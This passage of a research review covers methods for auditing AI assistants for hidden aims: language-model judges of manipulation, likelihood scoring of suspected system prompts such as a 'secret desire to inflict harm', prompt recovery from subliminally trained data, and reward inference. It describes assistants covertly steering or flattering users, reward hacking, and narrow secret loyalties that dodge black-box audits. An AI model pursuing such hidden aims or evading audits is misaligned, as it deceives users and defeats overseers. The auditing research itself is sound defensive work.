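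At 1% prevalence, the judge that catches 88% would need a false-alarm rate below 0.9% for half of its flags to be right. GPT-4.1 may achieve this for simulated consensus, where it made no errors when told the category. But that test included only 200 clean answers, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, only 40% of flags would be right.

Srivastav and colleagues argue that newer models do not close the gap, because without a category GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower F1 than GPT-4.1 (0.75 against 0.77). But F1 on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how well a model detects rare events. At 1% prevalence, about 7% of GPT-5.4's flags would be right, compared with 4% of GPT-4.1's, because GPT-5.4 has a lower false-alarm rate. The figure for o3, which had the worst F1 of the four models, would be 14%. All of these are still too low for anyone to act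 on a single flag, and more capable models have appeared since.

An auditor who wants to know whether an assistant *ever* steers its users can pool many answers instead. Suppose GPT-4.1 would flag exactly 10% of a clean assistant's answers. An assistant that promotes Mercedes in every answer about cars would stand out after a few dozen answers about cars. One that manipulates in 1% of its answers would raise the flag rate only to 10.8%, and the auditor would need about 12,000 answers to have a good chance of noticing. The auditor would also need to know the clean assistant's flag rate very precisely, and nobody knows that rate for a deployed assistant.

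This is partly because there is no agreed standard for a manipulation-free answer. In the laboratory, the team could compare a model's answers with the workflow's trigger on and off. No such comparison is available for a commercial assistant. People may also disagree about where helpful persuasion or personalisation becomes manipulation. If the assistant in the fund example spends a paragraph on fund A and a sentence on B, a judge needs some idea of how much space B should have had.

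Srivastav and colleagues consider their results a best case because the manipulation was overt, it happened within one reply, and each answer was labeled with only one category. Real manipulation may be subtler and spread over a long conversation, which should make it harder to catch. But the single label may make the measured rates somewhat understate what judges can do, because a judge that notices a real manipulation other than the planted one is marked as raising a false alarm. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that it can't explain the high miss rates.

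### Advertisements that people wrote

A test on human writing avoids the artificial manipulation but has weaker labels. In *CHASM*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,992 posts from RedNote, a Chinese social network full of product tips. They define a covert advertisement as a post whose author intends to promote something for direct payment from the brand and disguises this as ordinary content. In the dataset, 612 posts (12.3%) meet this definition, and another 1,127 discuss products without advertising them.

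The definition depends on a payment that the annotators could not see and had to infer from evidence such as purchase links, sales language and a focus on one brand. Their initial agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the team had three people vote on every post about a product. A detector that does well on this dataset has learned to match the judgments of careful readers, who would probably label a paid post "ordinary" if it showed no such evidence.

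Among the models that received only instructions, GPT-4o had the highest F1, at 0.597. It found 84% of the covert advertisements, but only 46% of the posts it flagged were covert advertisements. That corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 13%, similar to GPT-4.1's in the laboratory tests. Adding more detailed criteria to the instructions did not help. Nearly half of a sample of GPT-4o's errors were posts it flagged without sufficient evidence, including some that had nothing to do with a product.

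Fine-tuning on the dataset helped a great deal. The small model Qwen2.5-7B then found 73% of the advertisements, and 78% of the posts it flagged were advertisements, which works out to a false-alarm rate of about 3%. This does not necessarily contradict the failures of the classifiers above, because Zheng and colleagues trained and tested on posts from the same platform, half of them from roughly the last two months of collection. Nobody has shown that the trained model would recognise covert advertisements elsewhere.

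The fine-tuned model performed significantly worse when the researchers removed either the images or the comments. Sellers often put a purchase link in a comment or ask interested readers to message them privately, and the model's remaining errors most often came from missing clues in comments. Zheng and colleagues suggest that platforms also use an author's earlier posts and readers' reactions. Much of the evidence about a post's target is in its context, so a judge that sees only the prompt and the response has little of that evidence.

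### When a regulator can do without the target

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI assume a detection ability that does not yet exist. How serious this is depends on what the law requires someone to prove. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as adopted, prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system if all of the following hold:

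- The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- It does so "with the objective, or the effect" of substantially distorting how one or more people behave.
- The distortion works "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to somebody, or is "reasonably likely" to.

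Because the Act includes the words "or the effect", a regulator can prove the distortion instead of the target. Suppose a lender's chatbot falsely tells people in debt that an offer expires tonight, and many of them take loans they cannot repay. The regulator could show that the deadline was false and compare these customers with others who never saw it. It would not have to prove whether the lender wanted more loans or whether training on sales figures had produced the false deadline by itself. Under the Act's recitals, nobody needs to have intended the harm, but it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control.

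The word "purposefully" complicates this, since it suggests that somebody must have meant to use the technique, even if they didn't intend the result. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reads the provision as not strictly requiring intent, as long as use of the system results in the distortion. The EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the matter, because the guidelines announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) are not binding. About a year after the ban took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced enforcement action under it.

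The base-rate problem is worst for a regulator that scans the whole market for unknown forms of manipulation. It is much milder for one that investigates a single chatbot after complaints, because the prior is higher and the investigators know what to look for. Even then, a language-model judge's flags would not prove that the chatbot affected users, because manipulation detectors predicted belief change poorly in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. To prove an effect, the regulator would need data on what users did. If those data don't exist, or the effect is too small to measure, it would have to prove the chatbot's objective instead. A system prompt that orders the chatbot to push loans would be far stronger evidence of that objective than a language model's reading of the replies.

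## Comparing how probable the text is under each suspected aim

An investigator who can't get an assistant's system prompt can still guess what it contains and test each guess against the assistant's replies. Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how probable those replies would be if the guess were right. The fund example used invented figures for these probabilities, but a language model can calculate them because it is trained to assign probabilities to text. The calculation doesn't require asking the model for its opinion, and it can detect differences that a language-model judge misses.

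### Traits that mark unrelated text

Some of the best evidence that such differences exist comes from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. One language model, the teacher, receives a system prompt that gives it a trait, such as loving cats. It then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard every reply that isn't a list of numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student sometimes picks up the trait anyway. When asked for its favourite animal, it may answer with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

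The transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but it can fail even then. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) found that students built on two Llama 3 models hardly changed under the standard recipe.

Several explanations of how numbers can carry a preference are compatible with each other. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes that training entangles certain tokens, so that making "owl" more probable also makes "087" more probable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single vector added to the model's internal activations. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports measurable "preference gaps" in data from a biased teacher, even though the data look clean. If a system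 prompt slightly shifts the probabilities of many tokens, an observer who can compute those probabilities may be able to infer the prompt from the text.

### Scoring one answer under two descriptions

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, does this with a method called persona-header likelihood evaluation, or PHLE. It has five steps:

1. Choose two aims that the assistant might have, A and B, and write a short description of an assistant with each.
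2. Put description A at the top of a plain-text transcript, followed by the user's question.
3. Have a base model compute the probability that the transcript continues with the assistant's actual response.
4. Repeat this with description B.
5. Subtract the logarithm of the second probability from the logarithm of the first.

The result is the *log-likelihood ratio* of the response x to the question q:

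Λ(x) = log P(x | description A, q) − log P(x | description B, q)

A positive value favours A and a negative value favours B. With several responses, the investigator adds up their ratios. The method needs no training or labelled examples.

Using a base model relies on the persona selection model, a theory that a model learns to predict many kinds of characters from its original training text and that later training selects one of them to be the assistant. If the theory is right, a base model should already be able to predict, to some extent, how a secretly hostile assistant would write.

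Amram tested this on a small open model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct. One system prompt began, "You have a secret desire to inflict harm upon the user", then told the model that the situation offered no opportunity to act on it, so it should be helpful, harmless and honest. Another used the same wording for a secret desire to become the user's closest friend. The model gave short answers to 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a cashier who hands over too much change. Amram removed answers that contained telltale words and answers that a language model judged harmful or odd.

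The surviving answers look ordinary. One question concerned a group member who does little work but wants equal credit. The model with the harm prompt suggested a private talk and a fair division of the work. The model with the friendship prompt suggested raising the issue politely with the team and focusing on group learning. The base model gave the first answer twice the probability under the harm description as under the friendship description (a log-likelihood ratio for harm against friendship of +0.7), and gave the second about four times the probability under the friendship description (−1.4). Amram read many such pairs and found it very hard to see any secret intention in them.

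### The best test that the text allows

Suppose A and B are two known processes that could have written a text, and a test flags some texts as A's work. Flagging a particular text raises the share of A's texts that the test catches by that text's probability under A, and raises the false-alarm rate by its probability under B. To catch as much of A's work as possible for a fixed false-alarm rate, the test should first flag the text with the highest ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, then the next highest, until it reaches the permitted rate. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. It implies that no reader, human or machine, can beat the true likelihood ratio with the same texts.

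Amram computed the true ratio by using the model that wrote the answers to score them under the two real system prompts. This gives a ceiling, though a slightly inexact one because the ratio ignores the filtering. For secret harm against no hidden prompt, the ceiling was an AUC of 0.97 from a single answer, while the base model with its written descriptions reached 0.62. Two or three sentences of harmless advice therefore contain nearly enough evidence to identify the prompt, but the base model extracts only a small part of it.

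### Probabilities against verdicts

Amram compared PHLE with two judges, GPT-4.1 and the Olmo model that had written the answers. Each judge saw both candidate system prompts and one answer, and chose which prompt had produced the answer. The table gives each method's AUC when it pools thirty responses. The last column shows the higher of the two judges' scores.

| Prompts compared | Responses | Base model | Better judge |
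|---|---|---|---|
| Love of owls / love of trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Love of owls / love of eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Love of owls / no hidden prompt | Numbers | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Love of owls / love of trains | Advice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Love of owls / no hidden prompt | Advice | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Secret harm / no hidden prompt | Advice | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm / secret friendship | Advice | 0.88 | 0.64 |
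| Secret harm / secret friendship | Numbers | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The judges can do well when the prompt visibly changes the text. The owl-loving model used the word "I" in 56% of its advice, compared with 4% without the prompt, and the Olmo judge separated these two sets perfectly. On secret harm, GPT-4.1 was at chance and Olmo scored 0.36, which is worse than guessing, even though the near-perfect ceiling is calculated from Olmo's own probabilities. So a model can assign very different probabilities to a text under two prompts and still fail to identify, when asked, which prompt produced it. A stronger judge than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, might narrow the gap but could not pass the ceiling.

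An investigator will usually have more than two suspected aims to compare. Amram also scored answers under six descriptions: no hidden prompt, secret harm, secret friendship, a secret love of owls, an open love of owls and a love of trains. Picking the description with the highest total score was right 50% of the time with ten answers and 56% with thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. The judges performed at chance because they chose "no hidden prompt" for most answers.

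The list had to leave out the description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The base model gives almost any assistant's text its highest probability under that description, so it would win whatever the assistant's true aim. Amram's innocent alternative was a neutral description in which the assistant merely reads messages and replies. In the fund example, "honest judgement" is one of the four explanations, and the investigator would have to find a wording for it that doesn't win automatically.

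PHLE also works, to a degree, with a base model from a different developer. When the Qwen2.5 base model scored Olmo's answers, its scores separated secret harm from no hidden prompt with an AUC of 0.82. Qwen's assistant version reached only 0.61, even with the exact system prompts. Olmo's base model did about as well on Qwen's answers as Qwen's own base model. Amram suspects that base models resemble one another because developers train them on similar text, while their later training differs more. Separation across families was weaker between secret harm and secret friendship, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.68. Even so, someone investigating a commercial assistant could score its replies with an open base model and would not need the assistant's weights.

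### Why thirty answers do better than one

The rise from 0.62 to 0.96 for owls against trains is roughly what one would expect from adding up many weak clues. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ_A for responses written under prompt A, mean μ_B for those written under B, and the same standard deviation σ for both. The difference between a random A score and a random B score has mean μ_A − μ_B and standard deviation σ√2, and the AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

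AUC = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the investigator sums k scores, the gap between the means grows k times but the standard deviation grows only √k times. The quantity inside the brackets therefore grows √k times:

AUC for k responses = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one))

For a single-response AUC of 0.62, Φ⁻¹ is about 0.305. Multiplying by √30 gives 1.67, and Φ(1.67) is about 0.95, which is the predicted AUC for thirty responses. For ten responses the formula gives 0.83, and Amram measured 0.84. For secret harm against secret friendship, where the single-response AUC is 0.58, the formula gives 0.87 for thirty responses, and the measured value was 0.88.

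By the same arithmetic, a method that is wrong slightly more often than right on one response becomes almost always wrong when it pools many. This probably explains why one judge had an AUC of 0.02 when distinguishing the owl-lover's numbers from numbers generated with no hidden prompt.

It also assumes that the same aim shaped every response. If an assistant pushed fund A in only one answer in ten, the average gap would be a tenth as large, and the investigator would need about a hundred times as many answers, or 3,000 instead of 30.

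Pooling does not remove the base-rate problem either. If one assistant in a hundred had the secret-harm prompt and the scores were normally distributed with an AUC of 0.94, a threshold that caught half of these assistants would still be wrong about roughly three in four of the assistants it flagged.

### Searching without a list of suspects

PHLE can only choose among aims that someone has thought of. Hu and colleagues built SALVE (Search-Aided Latent VErbalization), which searches for the prompt itself. SALVE relies on a mathematical result about *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer.

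Let s* be the system prompt that generated the data, x a query and y a response drawn from the model under s*. For any other candidate prompt s, define the loss as the average surprise at the responses:

L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s)]

Subtracting the loss of the true prompt gives

L(s) − L(s*) = E[log (p(y | x, s*) / p(y | x, s))]

The right-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it can't be negative. The inverted fraction, p(y | x, s) / p(y | x, s*), has an average of at most 1 over responses drawn under s*, because the weights cancel the denominators and leave a sum of probabilities. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average log of the inverted fraction is at most zero. Inverting a fraction changes the sign of its log, so the average log of the original fraction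 is at least zero. No prompt can therefore have a lower expected loss than the one that generated the data.

Hu and colleagues extend a theorem about transformers, the type of network behind these models, to show that no other prompt ties with the correct one. If a transformer starts from random weights and is trained for a finite number of steps, then with probability one any two different prompts give different output probabilities, so the divergence is strictly positive for every wrong prompt.

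That divergence is also the average amount by which each response favours s* over s in a likelihood comparison, if the generating model does the scoring. The theorem guarantees only that the divergence is above zero, so two prompts that differ by a comma are distinguishable in principle but might require a very large number of responses. The data identify the prompt's wording but not the purpose behind it, since several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

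There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE searches for the best one in three stages. First, it replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, and tunes them by gradient descent to make the data as probable as possible. People can't read these vectors, so in the second stage SALVE keeps the soft prompt in place and prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt in words. The output is often generic, so the third stage builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of twelve rounds, SALVE samples 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best drafts so far, uses each extended draft as the system prompt, measures the loss on 256 training examples, and keeps the four drafts with the lowest loss.

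Hu and colleagues tried this on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when it was prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One prompt recovered from the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". LARGO, an earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words, succeeded in 17. The seven other optimizers failed in every run.

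Some of those failures came close by the numbers. The lower the loss, the better a prompt fits the data:

| System prompt | Average loss | Runs naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The true prompt | 0.410 | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| GBDA, which searches over strings of tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini proposing prompts | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | – |

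GBDA's prompts are gibberish, yet they fit the data almost as well as LARGO's readable ones. A recovered prompt can therefore fit well without being informative, and much of SALVE's success must come from having the model put its soft prompt into ordinary sentences. GPT-5.4-mini produced readable prompts, such as one for a strict solver of number puzzles, but they fit worse than the default. It optimizes well when the instruction shows in the text. In a control experiment, it always recovered the hidden instruction, which was to use only the digits 6 and 7.

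SALVE also recovered the animal from data that didn't change the student, including the data from the two Llama 3 models. An investigator therefore can't conclude that a dataset is clean just because a model trained on it behaves normally.

The experiment most relevant to manipulation used preference data, which consists of pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. From 740,000 existing pairs, Hu and colleagues selected the 25,000 in which a sycophantic system prompt most increased a model's preference for the better-rated response. No sycophantic assistant had written these texts, but training on the selected pairs made several models more sycophantic. SALVE then searched for the prompt that best explained the selection. One recovered prompt included "I will only compliment you", followed by unrelated text about carbohydrates. A language model read each recovered prompt and guessed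 how training on the data would change behaviour. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that often led to correct guesses. In a control using randomly chosen pairs, the guesses were almost never right. An investigator would not know in advance which of the three runs to believe, but the control result suggests that a prompt naming a specific trait is worth following up.

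### How far the two methods reach

Amram's secret-harm prompt told the model to behave well, and in tests where harm would have been easy, the model was harmful no more often than without the prompt, so its answers were not shaped to hurt anyone. PHLE detected the presence of a particular instruction, not what an answer was meant to make its reader do. An answer written to sell fund A should differ more from an honest one than these answers did, so the method may work better there, but neither paper tests it on covert persuasion.

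Nearly all the successes also involve aims that came from a prompt. When Hu and colleagues instead gave the teacher its preference by adding a learned vector to its activations, SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs it tried a prompt that named the animal but found one that fitted better, so the failures were not all due to the search missing such a prompt. A single paragraph may be unable to express everything such a change does to a model. Training can leave detectable traces, though. Amram fine-tuned new models on the secret-harm answers and sampled them with no system prompt. PHLE separated them from models trained on ordinary answers with an AUC of 0.94, although the models trained on secret-harm answers were no more harmful. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) similarly studies what ordinary word choices on unrelated inputs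 reveal about a model's private training. But a trained aim that activates only in rare situations may leave few traces elsewhere. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that audits of a model's outputs missed such an aim unless the auditor knew whom it served. An investigator with access to a student's weights can also examine how training changed them. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) recover subliminally transferred traits from those changes without knowing the trait beforehand.

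Filtering weakens the signal but doesn't always remove it. The identifiability proof assumes unfiltered responses drawn from the model's full range of probabilities. Hu and colleagues' data met neither condition, and SALVE still succeeded. Amram's filters were stricter, and PHLE still worked on most comparisons. But when the system prompts also included an instruction not to mention the model's animal, the AUC for owls against eagles in written advice fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Some of the original signal was probably ordinary vocabulary or style, which such an instruction can suppress.

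The descriptions have to be specific. Amram replaced "secretly wants to inflict harm" with a general statement that the assistant has a hidden intention. Scored against the neutral description, the general statement separated the secret-harm answers from ordinary ones just as well, with an AUC of 0.95. But it also separated the owl-lover's answers from ordinary ones perfectly, although the owl prompt contains no secret. In a direct comparison, the owl-lover's answers looked *more* like the product of a hidden intention than the secret-harm answers did. The general statement mostly detects the presence of a system prompt, and almost every commercial assistant has one, so a positive result would be very weak evidence of a hidden intention.

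The scores are also too extreme. If a sum of ratios were a true log-likelihood ratio, a total of +10 for secret harm would turn even odds into odds of about 22,000 to 1. Amram compared scores with the truth and found that, for sums of thirty answers in this comparison, the log-odds of secret harm were about 0.19 times the total, minus 2.13. A total of +10 then gives log-odds of −0.23, or a 44% chance of secret harm.

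An investigator can correct for this by giving the audited model each suspected aim as a system prompt, scoring the answers, and fitting a new slope and offset. In Amram's tests this removed most of the error. Borrowing the correction from a different model or a different pair of aims did not work, and in one case it was worse than ignoring the scores. The correction therefore requires permission to set the audited model's system prompt, which an ordinary user of a shopping site doesn't have. It also assumes that a model instructed to pursue an aim writes like one that acquired the same aim in training.

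The two methods need very different amounts of data. PHLE became useful with ten to thirty responses, which one person could collect in an afternoon. SALVE used 10,000 responses and the weights of a model to search with. When Hu and colleagues mixed unrelated numbers into the data, SALVE stopped naming the animal at about the dilution where students stopped acquiring the preference. Neither method helps much with one suspicious answer. On a single response, PHLE ranked secret harm above secret friendship only 58% of the time.

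## Recovering a reward function from a model's responses

If a model acquired its aim in training, there may be no hidden prompt to find. But training usually involved a reward function, which *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer from the model's resulting behaviour. Researchers developed IRL mainly for robots and other agents that move through physical space, and have only recently applied it to language models.

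### From behaviour to reward

Any IRL method needs an assumption about how reward shapes behaviour. Assuming that the agent always takes the best option works badly because it rules out mistakes. It also means that a reward function that gives every option the same score would fit any behaviour, since all options would be tied for best.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that better-rewarded behaviour is exponentially more probable. *X-MEN* (2022) gives the probability that an agent chooses a sequence of actions τ as

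P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward along the sequence and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible sequences, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A sequence with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as probable, and one with two more units is about 7.4 times as probable. The agent can make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rare.

To see why the form is exponential, suppose a researcher describes each sequence by some features, such as the number of compliments in a text, and measures their averages in the observed behaviour. Many probability distributions would produce those averages. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the averages. That distribution is exponential, with a reward that is a weighted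 sum of the features. The researcher then chooses the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. According to *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the researcher should adjust the weights in the direction of the difference between the observed features and those that the current weights predict. If the observed texts contain more compliments than predicted, the weight on compliments goes up.

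This version is a poor fit for language models. Z would be a sum over every possible text, and the method would attribute ordinary grammar to the reward, even though the model learned it from its original training text. Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself deals with the second problem.

### The log ratio of two models

Developers commonly tune a model to earn a high reward while staying close to the original, since a model that drifts too far may end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model answers prompt x with response y, and π(y|x) the same probability for the tuned model. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

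E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here the average is over the tuned model's responses, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, and β sets how much it costs to move away from the original. The best possible policy follows in four steps:

1. The divergence is an average of log(π / π₀), so the quantity to maximise is the average of R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).
2. Define a policy π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one.
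3. Taking logarithms gives R(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). If we put this in place of R in step 1, the π₀ terms cancel, and what remains is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).
4. Only the divergence now depends on π. It is never negative, and it is zero only if π and π\* are the same, so the best policy is π\*.

If training reached this optimum, the tuned model is π\*, and step 3 gives the reward:

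R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward for a response is β times the log ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the original, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds an auditing method on this result, although its formula omits β, which only changes the units. Amram used the same kind of log ratio to compare two suspected aims, but with the two descriptions in place of the tuned and original models. Among the responses to one prompt, those with the highest reward are also the strongest evidence that the tuned model, rather than the original, wrote them.

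Suppose that the original model answers the fund question in only two ways. In 20% of cases it flatters the user for choosing fund A, and in 80% it gives a plain comparison. After tuning, it flatters in 60% of cases and compares plainly in 40%. The log ratio is ln 3, or about 1.1, for the flattering answer and ln 0.5, or about −0.7, for the plain one. Both answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels when we subtract:

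R(flattering) − R(plain) = β (ln 3 − ln 0.5) = β ln 6 ≈ 1.8β

As a check, multiplying 20% by six and leaving 80% unchanged gives a ratio of 120 to 80, or 60% to 40%.

So the reward favoured the flattering answer on this prompt. An auditor couldn't have learned this from the tuned model alone. If the original model had already flattered 60% of the time, the gap would be zero, and the flattery would predate this round of training.

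The calculation leaves much unknown, even about the reward. An outside auditor usually doesn't know β, so they can compare only the relative sizes of reward gaps. The constant absorbs any amount that the reward adds to every answer to a prompt, so the auditor can't tell whether conversations with rich users earned more than conversations with poor ones. Training may also have stopped well short of the optimum.

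It determines even less about the target. The gap of 1.8β could have come from pleased users clicking thumbs-up, a bonus each time a user left their money in A, or a grader that favours long answers, if the flattering one was longer. More prompts can rule out some of these explanations, but some rewards provably can't be told apart by any amount of behaviour.

Anyone with the weights of both models can compute the log ratio for any text. But *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards defined by a language model's own probabilities rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens than separate reward models trained on the same data, and so generalise worse. A reworded compliment might therefore get a rather different log ratio, even if it means the same to a reader. Two of the three systems below train a separate reward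 model instead, and the third needs the original reward.

### Recovering a penalty on toxic text

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no earlier attempt to recover the reward behind a tuned language model. They tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they could compare it with the one they recovered. They used maximum-margin IRL, an older form of IRL that looks for a reward that scores the tuned model's text above the original model's by a clear margin. This method does not need the exponential assumption.

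In a toy experiment, the models completed sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}". Tuning eliminated the toxic adjectives. The recovered reward sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90.

The main experiment used 2,000 labelled comments from a public dataset, a quarter of them for testing. The paper reports that the recovered reward classified comments with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, but the figures in its appendix imply lower accuracies. The smaller model's reward correctly classified only half of the toxic test comments and 99% of the harmless ones, or about 75% overall. The larger model's reward correctly classified 95% of the toxic comments and 74% of the harmless ones, or about 85% overall.

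It's also unclear how much of this came from the tuned models' behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues describe the setup as learning from "perfect demonstrations", and the labelled comments seem to stand in for what a perfectly tuned model would write. If so, the result mostly shows that the method can learn to recognise toxicity from labelled examples.

The method failed when the tuning had hardly changed the model. The reward function recovered from the smaller model then classified every comment as harmless. This is expected from the log ratio, which is zero for every response if the two models behave identically.

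Joselowitz and colleagues also kept the reward function from each of 60 rounds of fitting. They compared eight that classified comments about equally well but gave very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic comments and others mainly favoured harmless ones. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the interpretation that suits them. It is probably a drawback for an auditor who wants to know the model's actual reward function.

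An outsider with outputs from both models could run this method, but they would already have to suspect toxicity. In the toy experiment, the researchers contrasted toxic outputs from the original model with non-toxic outputs from the tuned one, so they had sorted the outputs by the property they hoped to recover.

Members of the same group later replaced the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). They added the data in five rounds, and the distribution narrowed each time. When they retrained a model on the reward from the first round, it wrote repetitive text that broke off abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as training on the true reward. On a helpfulness task, the recovered reward identified the tuned model's response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for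 guessing. Increasing the model's size from one billion to eight billion parameters barely helped.

A narrow distribution is reassuring only if the true reward has the assumed form, in this case a weighted sum of fixed text features. If it doesn't, more data can make the auditor confident in a wrong answer.

Both papers define the reward on the response alone. That is reasonable for toxicity, but such a reward can't represent *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the facts support. "Keep your money in fund A" agrees with a user who likes A and disagrees with one who likes B, but a reward that ignores the prompt gives it the same score in both cases.

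### Picking out the tuned model's response

Beigi and colleagues include the prompt. They also avoid computing Z(x) by turning the problem into a multiple-choice test. For each prompt, they collect one response from the tuned model and four from the original, then train a network to pick out the tuned model's response. The network gives each response a score R, and its probability for response i is

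exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ))

By Bayes' rule, the chance that response i came from the tuned model is proportional to π(yᵢ|x) / π₀(yᵢ|x), the factor by which tuning made it more probable. By the earlier derivation, this factor equals exp(R/β) / Z(x). All five responses share the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. A network that does the test as well as possible must therefore have learned the reward in units of β, up to the constant for each prompt, without needing to calculate the probability of any text.

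The team tested this on versions of Llama-2-7B tuned with five known reward models, using 50,000 pairs of responses. The rank correlation between recovered and true scores was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results include lower values.) The recovered and true rewards favored the same response in 84% to 88% of pairs. In one test, cutting the data to 5,000 pairs lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.79. The team then retrained the original model on the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to the tuned model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, which is close to an even split.

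A network's score doesn't show which qualities of a response it rewards. To identify them, Beigi and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The score is then a sum of contributions from these features. They looked for features with unusually large contributions in examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. For a model with a bias toward long answers, they found 22 such features, which GPT-4o's summaries grouped into wordy elaboration, restating the same point, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In three settings, the combined contribution of such features separated hacked responses from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91.

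This method comes close to inferring a model's aim from its behaviour, but someone must first supply 100 to 500 examples of the reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. They mention sycophancy as one kind of reward hacking, but they tested the method on excessive length, excessive refusals and an artificial setting. To look for flattery, an auditor would need examples already known to be flattery.

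The method needs only samples from the two models, not the reward or the training records, so an outsider can run the recovery step on an open model if the developer has published the versions from before and after tuning. For a commercial assistant, the earlier version is usually unavailable. A base model from another company could replace it, as in some of Amram's tests, but the recovered "reward" would also include every other difference between the two companies' models.

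### Putting a reward into words

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to describe a reward in plain language. Their system, Obj-Disco, uses a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. It builds a list of objectives by repeating the following steps:

1. Find the prompts on which the current list predicts the reward worst.
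2. Show a language model how the responses to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and ask what training seems to encourage.
3. Have a language model score responses on each suggested objective, and pick the one that most improves the prediction of the reward when added to a weighted sum.
4. Keep it only if different judges score it similarly and the scores follow a regular trend over training.

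The paper's problem statement mentions only the checkpoints, but Obj-Disco also needs the reward scores, because its first and third steps compare predictions with the actual reward for each response. It translates a reward that the auditor already has, whereas IRL infers an unknown one. In a variant for models tuned on example answers, the training loss replaces the reward, and an outsider wouldn't have that either. A developer could run Obj-Disco, as could a regulator with the power to demand checkpoints and reward scores. Anyone else could tune their own model on a published reward model and study that, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues did.

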